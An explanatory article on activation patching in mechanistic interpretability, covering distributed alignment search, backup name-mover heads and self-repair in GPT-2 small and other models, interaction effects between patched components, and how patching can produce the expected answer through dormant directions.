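# Hidden pathways in activation patching: when an intervention gives the expected answer by a route the network does not use

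## What activation patching does and what its success is taken to show

Activation patching is a technique for finding out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. The experimenter runs the network on one input, replaces part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on a different input, and records how the output changes. It is one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks from their components. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis as other names for the technique.

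Researchers like patching because it tests cause and effect. Comparing a network's states on two inputs can show that the network contains a piece of information, but overwriting a state shows whether anything later depends on it. The replacement may also put the network in a condition that no ordinary input produces. This can activate a hidden pathway, which is a unit, direction or subcircuit that is inactive on ordinary inputs of the kind under study and affects the output only under an intervention. The answer then changes as the experimenter predicted, but the network's native pathway, the computation it carries out on ordinary inputs, may be quite different.

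### The parts of a transformer

Most of the experiments concern transformers, the networks behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at one token position is called the residual stream. Each layer adds an update to the stream, so the stream after any layer is the sum of the token's initial vector and all the updates so far.

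Attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers produce the updates. An attention head brings information into a position from the residual streams at that position and earlier ones. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer vector of hidden units, applies a simple nonlinear function to each unit, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down-projection, to return it to the stream's width. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used throughout this literature, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden units and the stream has 768 numbers at each position.

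One common nonlinear function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. A ReLU unit can therefore output exactly zero for a class of inputs and become active only when its incoming signal passes a threshold. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Exponentiating and normalising the logits gives the probabilities for the next token.

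### One patch, step by step

In the usual illustration, a language model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter wants to find where the network holds the information that separates the two answers.

1. Source run: run the network on the Eiffel Tower prompt and store its state at a chosen place, for instance the residual stream at one layer and one token position.
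2. Base run: run the network on the Colosseum prompt and record the answer, "Rome".
3. Patched run: run the Colosseum prompt again, overwrite the state at the chosen place with the stored one, and let all later layers compute as usual.

If the patched run gives "Paris", the result suggests that the chosen component matters for recalling a landmark's location, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) put it in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) use slightly stronger wording in *PatchLens*, a browser tool that lets non-experts run such experiments. They describe the patched state as "causally sufficient" for the source answer in the base context. In their demonstration, a single patch at layer 20, taken from the token "Tower", changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". Researchers normally repeat the patch across layers, positions and many pairs of prompts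 before drawing conclusions.

The choice of prompts determines what a patch can detect. Heimersheim and Nanda compare several source prompts for the same Colosseum prompt. Patching from a prompt about the Louvre identifies the components that process the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt identifies where the network stores the language. Anything the two prompts share stays fixed, so patching does not detect it, and the result holds only for the distribution of prompts in the experiment.

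What a patch tests also depends on which run receives it. Copying a state from a correct run into an incorrect one tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. For example, if a component responds only when two earlier components both carry the right signal, restoring just one of them has no effect, but corrupting either one breaks the behaviour.

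### Patching a single direction

Let h_b be the base state at the chosen place, h_s the source state, and Δ = h_s − h_b their difference. Whole-state patching replaces h_b with h_b + Δ, which equals h_s. The new state is therefore one the network produced, though for another prompt.

A whole state mixes many pieces of information, and a good deal of evidence suggests that networks encode concepts along directions that need not line up with individual neurons. Subspace patching therefore replaces only part of the state. For a direction v of length 1, the product v·Δ is the distance between the two states along v, and the patched state is

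h_p = h_b + v(v·Δ).

For example, if h_b = (2, 1), h_s = (7, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), then Δ = (5, 0) and v·Δ = 3, so h_p = (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4). The patch changes the component along v from its base value, 2, to its source value, 5, and leaves the component perpendicular to v at its base value. But the second coordinate, which was 1 in both runs, is 3.4 after the patch.

The next matrix, W, determines whether such a change has any effect. Its null space is the set of directions n for which Wn = 0. Adding one of them to a state h does not change the output, because W(h + n) = Wh. The row space consists of the directions at right angles to the null space, and moving the state along any of them changes the output. If W = (1 0) in the example, only the first coordinate affects the output, so the move from 2 to 3.8, which lies in the row space, has an effect, and the move from 1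 to 3.4, which lies in the null space, has none. If W = (0 1), only the second coordinate affects the output, and the patch passes on 3.4, a value that neither run contained. This is how a patch can activate a dormant direction, one that hardly varies on ordinary inputs.

Null spaces are large in real networks. The down-projection in GPT-2 small maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 dimensions, so its null space has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the hidden space. The hidden units affect the model's output only through the down-projection, so a change to them that lies entirely in its null space cannot alter that output.

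For several directions at once, the formula becomes h_p = h_b + PΔ, where P is the projection onto the chosen subspace. Whole-state patching is the case where P leaves Δ unchanged. Mean-difference patching does not use an individual source run. The experimenter averages the states over many inputs of each class to get μ_s and μ_b, then adds a multiple of their difference, which gives h_p = h_b + α(μ_s − μ_b). The experimenter is free to choose α. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, choose it from a range that goes up to 5, which is large enough to overshoot the class the patch is meant to imitate.

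### Learning the direction

The experimenter still needs a way to find the direction to patch. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds one by gradient descent. DAS starts from a hypothesis written as a small algorithm with named variables. For any pair of base and source inputs, the experimenter runs the algorithm on the base input, but with one variable set to the value it takes on the source input. The result is a counterfactual answer c, which the patched network should also give if the hypothesis is right and the patch has changed the corresponding variable in the network.

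DAS then rotates both states with a matrix R, swaps the first k coordinates, and rotates back:

h_p = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_b + D R h_s],

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix with k ones followed by zeros. Because R is a rotation, its inverse is its transpose Rᵀ, and the expression reduces to h_b + RᵀDRΔ. This is the earlier formula with P = RᵀDR. For k = 1, the direction v is the first row of R.

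The training loss, in the form that Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give, is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(c | x, h_p),

the average, over N patches, of the negative log probability that the network assigns to the counterfactual answer c, given the base input x and the patched state. Gradient descent adjusts R alone and leaves the network's weights frozen. The experimenter has to fix k in advance; Boundless DAS, the variant in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size of the subspace too, through a mask with values between 0 and 1. The loss depends only on the final answer, and no term in it concerns the route from the patched state to that answer.

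Geiger and colleagues use a network with two hidden units, which computes the logical "and" of two inputs, to show why a rotation can help with patching. The network rotates its input by 20 degrees, adds the two hidden values and subtracts 1.8; a positive score means "true". Its hidden state is (−0.34, 0.94) on the base input (false, true) and (0.60, 1.28) on the source input (true, true). Swapping only the first hidden unit gives (0.60, 0.94) and a score of −0.26, so the network outputs "false" where the algorithm requires "true". Patching along v = (0.94, 0.34) gives (0.60, 1.28) and a score of 0.08, which is the right answer, because the network holds the first input as a separate variable spread over both units.

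They then trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. They hypothesized that the network first computes whether the objects within each pair are equal. In a first layer of 16 units, DAS found subspaces for which every patch produced the predicted answer. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60% at best, where guessing yields 50%.

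### Scoring a patch

Each of those percentages is an interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the network gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the algorithm.

The other common measure is the logit difference, which is the network's score for one answer minus its score for another and equals the log odds between them. On a task in which GPT-2 small completes a sentence with one of two names, Makelov and colleagues report an average difference of about 3.5. At that difference, the model gives the correct name about 33 times (e^3.5) the probability of the other. Liu and Chen call a patch successful when the logit difference has the sign expected for the source prompt.

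Makelov and colleagues prefer measuring the logit difference to counting changed answers. Several components often contribute to one answer, so patching one of them may consistently remove half of the logit difference but almost never change which name has the highest logit. Interchange accuracy for that patch would be near zero, even though patching three such components together would reverse the prediction.

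### From a changed output to a claim about mechanism

When a patch scores well on either measure, researchers usually conclude that the patched part carries the concept in the network's own computation. Liu and Chen describe this as the most common claim that people draw from such experiments. This claim about mechanism is an inference. The patch directly demonstrates only a weaker claim about control, that setting that part of the state to a particular value changes the output in a particular way.

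According to Makelov and colleagues, for patching to locate a concept, a patch should work if and only if the patched part faithfully represents that concept in the model's computation. It is plausible that if v encodes the concept, overwriting the value along v should normally change the output accordingly. But an experimenter who treats a successful patch as a discovery relies on the converse, that a working patch must have found such a v, and nothing in the procedure guarantees this.

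The original DAS experiments already give reasons for caution. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a language model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They reached 100% interchange accuracy for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". But a further search split the same subspace almost perfectly into two representations, one for each word's identity. The patch had controlled the entailment judgment even though the subspace did not contain a single entailment variable.

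They also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance. In small networks it could not raise interchange accuracy at all, and they take this as a check that the method does not create behaviour out of random structure. But accuracy did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. A wide enough layer evidently contains directions that steer the output even in an untrained network.

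*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to illustrate what an intervention can show. If changing a model's internal state makes it refuse a request, the experiment supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that this is the refusal mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new attempts to get around it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, applies the same caution to steering, which alters a model's behaviour by changing its internal state along a chosen direction. Because the intervention may work through unintended pathways, the review treats success as evidence of causal influence but not by itself as an explanation.

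*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows that two interventions can both produce the intended output while making largely different changes to a model's activations. The paper identifies a subspace, called a register, that holds the current state of a step-by-step computation. Editing the register directly produced the intended next state 80% of the time, and adding a steering vector did so on 64.3% of held-out examples. The steering update was 2.19 times as large as the matching edit and lay mostly outside the register, which could not be seen from the outputs alone.

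Either intervention may be enough if the goal is only to change the output. The score alone does not establish how the network normally produces that output, because a patch can produce the predicted answer through a hidden pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. A patch can also damage the network's behaviour in ways that the tested output does not reveal and that appear only in other contexts.

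## Backup components that switch on when another is removed

The first clear case of a pathway that switches on under intervention came from a study of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) removed the attention heads that supplied the right name, but the model still gave that name almost as strongly as before because other heads began to supply it.

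### The indirect object identification task

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A simple algorithm solves the task by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice, and outputting the other.

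Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit containing 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. A circuit is a subset of components that accounts for a behaviour. A head "attends" to the positions it takes most of its information from.

At the second "John", several groups of heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry this information to the last position in the sentence, where it reduces the attention that the name mover heads pay to "John". The name mover heads therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output. The three name mover heads are L9H9 (layer 9, head 9, counting from zero), L9H6 and L10H0. Two negative name mover heads, L10H7 and L11H10, instead lower the score of the name they attend to.

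The S-inhibition heads transmit two signals, which name is repeated and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching these heads from source prompts in which only one signal differed. Reversing the position signal lowered the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model favoured the wrong name. Replacing the repeated name with a random one at the same position lowered it only to 2.45.

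### Removing the name movers

Ablation, or knockout, is a form of activation patching that removes a component by replacing its value with one that carries no useful information about the task. The replacement may be zero (zero ablation), an average over many inputs (mean ablation) or the component's value on another input (resample ablation). Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated.

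Removing all three name movers at once lowered the logit difference by only 5%. When Wang and colleagues measured how much each remaining head now contributed directly to the logits, they found a new set of heads supplying the answer. They selected the eight with a direct effect above 2% after the knockout, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary, and named them backup name mover heads. Four behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and two attend mainly to the subject. Both negative name movers also opposed the right name less strongly after the knockout, and one of them, L10H7, began to support it.

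A circuit can therefore reproduce a model's behaviour and still omit components that the model is able to use. Wang and colleagues describe a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and answers if either succeeds. One circuit alone matches the full model, but if it is removed, the model still works through the other circuit, which the explanation omits. They therefore required a circuit and the full model to agree even after any subset of the circuit is removed from both. Their own circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference, but a greedy search found subsets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the model's original logit difference of 3.56.

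They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards redundancy.

### Self-repair in larger models and ordinary text

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured each layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top answer. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to that logit if everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on other prompts and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it should be at least as large because removing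 a layer's output can also disrupt later layers.

In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP layers, which normally lower the top answer's logit, lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the changes after a removal. Almost all of the compensation there came from the MLP layers lowering the logit less.

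This model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary for self-repair, although it may have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent itself occasionally breaks components during training, which would favor robustness as dropout does.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from narrow tasks and whole layers to single heads on general text. Their main experiment removed each head of Pythia-1B in turn over one million tokens of The Pile, the dataset on which the model was trained, and they repeated the measurement in other model families. They define

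self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE,

where Δlogit is the change in the right token's logit and ΔDE is the change in the removed head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and its removal costs only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed it in every family, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. For some tokens it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

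Part of the recovery after a head is removed comes from LayerNorm rather than from backup components. Before computing the logits, a transformer applies LayerNorm, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. The output of a head that supports the right answer usually points in a similar direction to the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller, and the division then amplifies everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this alone makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they treat the number as a rough indication.

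Another part comes from what they call anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. In Llama-7B, one of the 11,008 neurons in a layer compensated in this way for at least 10% of a particular head's effect in over 40% of the cases where that head mattered most. The neurons responsible differed between prompts.

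### How an important head comes to look unimportant

Suppose head A adds 2.0 to the logit difference, and head B adds nothing while A is active but 1.8 once A is removed. The logit difference is 2.0 in the intact model, 1.8 without A and 2.0 without B. An experimenter who removes one head at a time will credit A with 0.2 and B with 0, and may leave both out of the circuit. But removing both reduces the logit difference to 0, so leaving them out would be a false negative, in which the experiment misses a component the behaviour depends on.

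Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that, on the name task, removing the three name movers changed a logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28, while removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They also prove that, in the intact model, a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same derivative of the output and the same effect when removed alone. Detectors that rely on such measurements therefore cannot always tell them apart.

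To fix this, they measure each head's effect with the name movers present and again with them removed, then rank heads by how much their effect grows. In the example above, B would score 1.8 − 0 = 1.8. This ranking identified the eight backups with an area under the ROC curve of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best standard method they tried on the intact model reached 0.665. When they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on disturbing the model.

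Makelov and colleagues had already reported the opposite error, a false positive, in the same circuit in 2023. They found that patching a certain MLP direction changes the answer, although the model does not normally use that direction. In both errors, a pathway that was inactive in the base run contributes to the patched output. This pathway can preserve the original answer, which leads the experimenter to underrate a component the model was using, or produce the predicted new answer, which leads the experimenter to credit a component the model was not using.

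### Interaction effects between patched components

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a general account of why patching mismeasures the effects of components like A. It starts from causal mediation analysis, which splits a cause's effect into the parts that pass through different intermediate variables. Here the cause is a change of prompt and the intermediate variable is a component M. Let x be a prompt with a repeated name and x′ the same sentence with three unrelated names. Let Y(p, q) be the logit difference when the network runs on prompt p with M set to the value it has on prompt q.

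The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the loss from patching M's value on x′ into a base run on x:

NIE = Y(x, x) − Y(x, x′).

The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the gain from patching in the other direction, with x′ as the base prompt:

PIE = Y(x′, x) − Y(x′, x′).

Their difference is the interaction, INT = NIE − PIE. It measures how much the effect of M depends on the rest of the network. (Judea Pearl's original definition gives the name "natural indirect effect" to what Vaidyanathan and colleagues, following a later convention, call the pure one.)

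In the example of head A, if backup B works only when the prompt contains a repeated name, then Y(x, x) = 2.0, Y(x, x′) = 1.8, Y(x′, x) = 2.0 and Y(x′, x′) = 0. The pure effect of A is 2.0 and its natural effect is 0.2. The interaction is −1.8, which is the backup's compensation.

Interactions arise because a patch replaces M's output but leaves everything that bypasses M, including the rest of the residual stream, as it was in the base run. Later layers combine the two nonlinearly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

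INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where δ_M and δ_B are the changes in M's output and in its bypass between the two prompts, and H̄ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the logit difference with respect to the stream. If the later layers were linear, H̄ would be zero and the two directions of patching would agree. They also agree approximately when the prompts are very similar. For a grammar task in which one word changes between singular and plural, the two effects ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (rank correlation 0.996). For the name task with three unrelated names the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15.

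These are their averages for some of the heads in the circuit, over 1,000 pairs of prompts:

| Head | Role | PIE | INT | NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 |
| L5H5 | Induction (detects the repeated name) | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
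| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest pure effect of all 144 heads but only the twelfth-largest natural effect. L9H6 has the second-largest pure effect but ranks near the bottom by natural effect, because removing it improves the answer. Ranking by pure effect doesn't solve the problem, because it misses heads like L5H5, whose contribution depends on other heads that respond to the repeated name. Using more similar prompts doesn't solve it either. When the two names are just swapped, the rankings nearly agree, but only because both now leave out the induction heads.

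When an experimenter patches two components together, the combined effect is

NIE(A) + NIE(B) + xINT(A, B),

where the last term is the interaction between them. In the example it is 2.0 − 0.2 − 0 = 1.8. A positive value means that each component matters more once the other is gone, as one would expect of a backup. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same pattern in the early MLP layers of GPT-2 small, on a task where the model completes a range of years. Removing MLP 1 cost 0.374 and removing MLP 2 cost 0.517, but removing both cost 1.107.

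Of the four backup name movers that most resemble name movers, three had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. L10H2's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. The effects of two heads that had counted against the right name changed more. L11H2, one of the eight backups, went from −0.36 to 0.24, and the negative name mover L10H7 went from −1.25 to 0.27.

This seems to conflict with Gong and colleagues' result, since they recovered the eight backups by their growth. But they measured changes across the whole output distribution, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured only the difference between two names. Wang and colleagues had chosen the eight by the size of their direct effect after the knockout. A head could have a large effect at that point without having grown much, so a head labelled "backup" was not necessarily off beforehand.

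The effect of removing a whole group of heads can even reverse. Removing all the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has already been removed. As a result, removing every attention head in the model lowers the logit difference less than removing the circuit alone.

### Whether a backup is a native or a hidden pathway

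On the name task, a backup head that is inactive until the name movers are removed fits the definition of a hidden pathway. But the definition is relative to a class of inputs, and Rushing and Nanda observed backup name movers moving names in more general text without any intervention. They also gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began to move names. Both results suggest that the two kinds of head respond to the same signal, and that the earlier heads usually act on it first. On this view, a backup is a native pathway that is idle on one kind of sentence.

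Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that much self-repair involves no switching on at all. They vary a component gradually between its value on one statement and its value on a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and they measure how much a later unit r contributes to the model's true-or-false verdict. A unit that switched on in an emergency would stay flat and then rise past some threshold. Instead they found roughly a straight line,

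E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ,

where λ is 1 at the component's normal value and −1 at its value on the opposite statement, and own_r is the part of the contribution that does not depend on the component. If γ_r is negative, the unit is already opposing the component in the intact model, and a removal merely releases that opposition. Across four models, 68 of the 81 units they tested had a slope reliably different from zero, and for 52 of these it was negative.

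This explanation fits anti-erasure neurons and the negative name movers, which are clearly active on ordinary inputs. It explains less of the original case, where only seven of the ten name-circuit heads that the intervention could reach followed the line, all with negative slopes. Ahmad and colleagues chose their 81 units for having weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for other units.

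Both kinds of compensation seem to occur together. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studies Pythia-410M while removing, one by one, its first ten retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text.

When the retrieval heads are removed, the heads that normally lower the copied word's score almost stop doing so, as Ahmad and colleagues would predict, while the backup heads contribute more. A second experiment in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* cuts only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to selected later heads. This cut also weakens the suppression, but the backup heads hardly respond. Their larger contribution in the first experiment must therefore depend on changes that reach them indirectly, and a fixed opposition to the removed heads' output does not explain it.

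## How patching one direction can switch on a dormant one

A patch along a direction v can change the output only if the base and source states differ along v and later layers respond to a change along v. A direction that carries a concept the network uses meets both conditions. Makelov and colleagues showed that v can also meet both by combining a direction that meets only the first condition with another that meets only the second. Patching along this combination changes the answer through a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. They call this an interpretability illusion because an experimenter who looks only at the answer will conclude that the network represents the concept along v.

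### Disconnected and dormant directions

A direction is disconnected if no change along it ever alters the output. In an MLP layer, every direction in the null space of the down-projection is disconnected. The hidden state can still vary along such a direction between inputs, and may even differ reliably between two kinds of sentence, although nothing later in the network depends on the difference.

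A direction is dormant if it could change the output but does not on the inputs under study. More precisely, Makelov and colleagues define a direction as dormant if replacing the state's value along it with the value from another input of the same kind almost never changes the output noticeably, but some other value would change it substantially. Dormancy therefore depends on the inputs, just as a backup head can be idle on one kind of sentence and active on another. The derivation below uses the simplest case, in which the value along the dormant direction is the same for every input.

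Let n be a disconnected direction and q a dormant one, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. Their sum has length √2, so the mixed direction of length 1 is

v = (n + q)/√2.

With Δ as before the difference between the source and base states, their distance along v is

v·Δ = (n·Δ + q·Δ)/√2 = (n·Δ)/√2,

because the states do not differ along q. The patch moves the base state by this distance along v:

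h_p = h_b + [(n·Δ)/√2] × [(n + q)/√2] = h_b + ½(n·Δ)(n + q).

The state has now moved by ½(n·Δ) along n and by the same amount along q, where it never varied before. Multiplying by the down-projection W removes the movement along n, because Wn = 0, and leaves

W h_p = W h_b + ½(n·Δ)Wq.

The last term is a new contribution to the layer's output. Its factor of ½ comes from two projections, each of which multiplies by 1/√2. The first projects the difference along n onto v, and the second projects the resulting change along v onto q.

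Patching along n alone changes the hidden state, but W removes the change. Patching along q alone changes nothing because q·Δ = 0. Patching the whole plane spanned by n and q also has no effect, because the update n(n·Δ) + q(q·Δ) equals n(n·Δ), which W removes. A patch along v can therefore succeed even though patching a larger subspace that contains v has no effect.

A patch moves the activation furthest along the dormant direction q when the patched direction v is an equal mixture of q and the disconnected direction n. If v = n cos α + q sin α, the patch moves the activation along q by (n·Δ) cos α sin α. The factor cos α sin α peaks at ½ when α is 45 degrees and is still 0.43 at 30 degrees. DAS searches for the direction with the largest effect on the answer, so a direction it finds by this mechanism should have disconnected and dormant parts of roughly equal length.

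### A network with three hidden units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a small linear network that outputs whatever number it receives:

h = x(1, 0, 1), y = (0, 2, 1)·h.

The third hidden unit carries x to the output. The first unit also holds x, but its output weight is 0, so it is disconnected. The second unit is 0 for every input, but its output weight is 2, so it is dormant.

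Take x = 1 as the base input and x = 5 as the source input. The hidden states are h_b = (1, 0, 1) and h_s = (5, 0, 5), and Δ = (4, 0, 4). Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives

v·Δ = 4/√2 ≈ 2.83,

v(v·Δ) = (2, 2, 0),

h_p = (3, 2, 1),

y = 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The network outputs 5, as it does on the source input. The same happens for any pair of inputs, because the output weight of 2 on the second unit cancels the factor of ½. Patching the third unit gives the hidden state (1, 0, 5), and the output is again 5. Interchange accuracy is perfect for both patches, so it cannot distinguish them.

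The hidden states do differ. In (3, 2, 1), the third unit still has its base value and contributes 1 to the output. The other 4 comes from the second unit, which no input activates. The patch left the native pathway unchanged and added a correction of the right size through another pathway. This description treats the three units as the natural axes of the hidden layer, but Makelov and colleagues note that v would look like the faithful direction after a suitable rotation.

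### The layer 8 MLP of GPT-2 small

Anyone can choose weights that produce this effect, so the toy network does not show that the effect occurs in trained models. In the 2024 conference version of the paper, Makelov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, which a single clear example would confirm. They predict that some trained language model has an MLP layer with a direction along which patching strongly shifts the answer, and that the shift shrinks greatly when the experimenter removes the part of the direction in the null space of the down-projection.

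They looked for one in GPT-2 small's circuit for the name task. The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, which write the position signal, and the name movers in layers 9 and 10, which read it. It receives the signal along with everything else in the stream, but Wang and colleagues had not found that the MLP contributes significantly to the task.

The test prompts come in pairs such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with the first two names swapped. The right answer to both is "Mary". If a patch transfers the position signal from one prompt to the other, the name movers should attend to the wrong position and the model should answer "John".

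Makelov and colleagues trained DAS to find a single direction in the hidden units of the layer 8 MLP at the last token. They used several hundred pairs of prompts, half with the same two names in both prompts and half with four different names. Training maximised the logit difference in favour of the name that would be right if the position signal came from the source prompt.

To score the result, they compare the logit difference before and after the patch. The fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) is

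FLDD = 1 − LD_patched / LD_base,

where LD is the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one, and the reported figure is an average over prompts. An FLDD of 0% means that the patch changed nothing. At 100% the two names have equal logits, and above 100% the model favours the wrong name. A negative FLDD means that the patch made the model more confident in the right name.

The table gives the scores for four patches of the MLP's hidden units and for the corresponding patches of the residual stream after layer 8. The row-space and null-space parts are defined slightly differently for the stream, as explained below.

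| Patched part | MLP: FLDD | MLP: interchange accuracy | Stream: FLDD | Stream: interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |
| Whole state | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the learned MLP direction reduces the logit difference by 46.7%. On a prompt with the test set's average difference of 3.3, that leaves about 1.8, so the odds in favour of the right name fall from about 27:1 to about 6:1. The model rarely changes its answer (interchange accuracy is 4.2%). Makelov and colleagues still consider the shift substantial for one direction in one layer at one token, because four heads write the position signal and mainly three heads read it. FLDD alone would make the layer look like an important part of the circuit.

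Patching the entire hidden state of the same layer slightly raises the model's confidence in the right name. If the layer carried the position signal to the name movers by itself, this patch should have lowered that confidence at least as much as patching one direction did.

### The row-space test

To find out why the learned direction works, Makelov and colleagues split it into two parts at right angles, v = v_null + v_row, where v_null lies in the null space of the down-projection and v_row lies in its row space. They then patch along each part separately.

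Since v_null cannot affect the layer's output, removing it should barely weaken the patch if v_row carries the position signal. If v_row is dormant, the patch should lose its effect, because the difference between the two prompts came from v_null. The result was close to the second prediction. Keeping only the row-space part reduced the FLDD from 46.7% to 13.5%, and the null-space part alone had no effect, as follows from the algebra.

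Because 13.5% remains, the row-space part is only approximately dormant. The lengths of the two parts give an estimate of how much this matters. The null-space part has length 0.65 and the row-space part 0.75, close to the 0.71 each that the equal mixture predicts. A patch along v moves the activation along the row-space direction by 0.75 × 0.65 = 0.49 times the natural difference along the null-space direction, plus 0.75² = 0.56 times the natural difference along the row-space direction. If the logit difference responds roughly in proportion, the second term accounts for 0.56 × 13.5%, or about 8 percentage points of the FLDD, and the other 39 points come from the null-space difference, which the down-projection would normally discard.

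Two other measurements support this account. The hidden states for the two name orders are much further apart along the null-space part than along the row-space part. Makelov and colleagues also measured how much the MLP's output pushes the name movers' attention towards one name or the other. In ordinary runs, this push depends only weakly on name order. After the patch, it depends strongly on name order and has the opposite sign, so the patched layer is sending the name movers a position signal that it does not normally send.

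### The same search in the residual stream

DAS does not always find such directions. When Makelov and colleagues trained it on the residual stream after layer 8, still at the last token, patching along the resulting direction gave an FLDD of 140.7% and reversed about three quarters of the answers.

The row-space test needs an adjustment here because many later components read the stream, and Makelov and colleagues checked that no direction in it lies in the null space of all of them. They instead used the query matrices of the three name movers, which each head applies to the stream at the current position to work out where to attend. Together these matrices read 192 of the stream's 768 dimensions. The part of the learned direction within those 192 dimensions is its row-space part, and the rest is its null-space part.

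The learned direction has 91% of its length in the row space, the space that the name movers read, compared with half for a random direction. Patching the row-space part alone still gives an FLDD of 127.5%, so the effect does not depend on a large disconnected part. Patching the null-space part alone has a small effect, 13.9%, presumably because other heads, such as the backup name movers, can read it.

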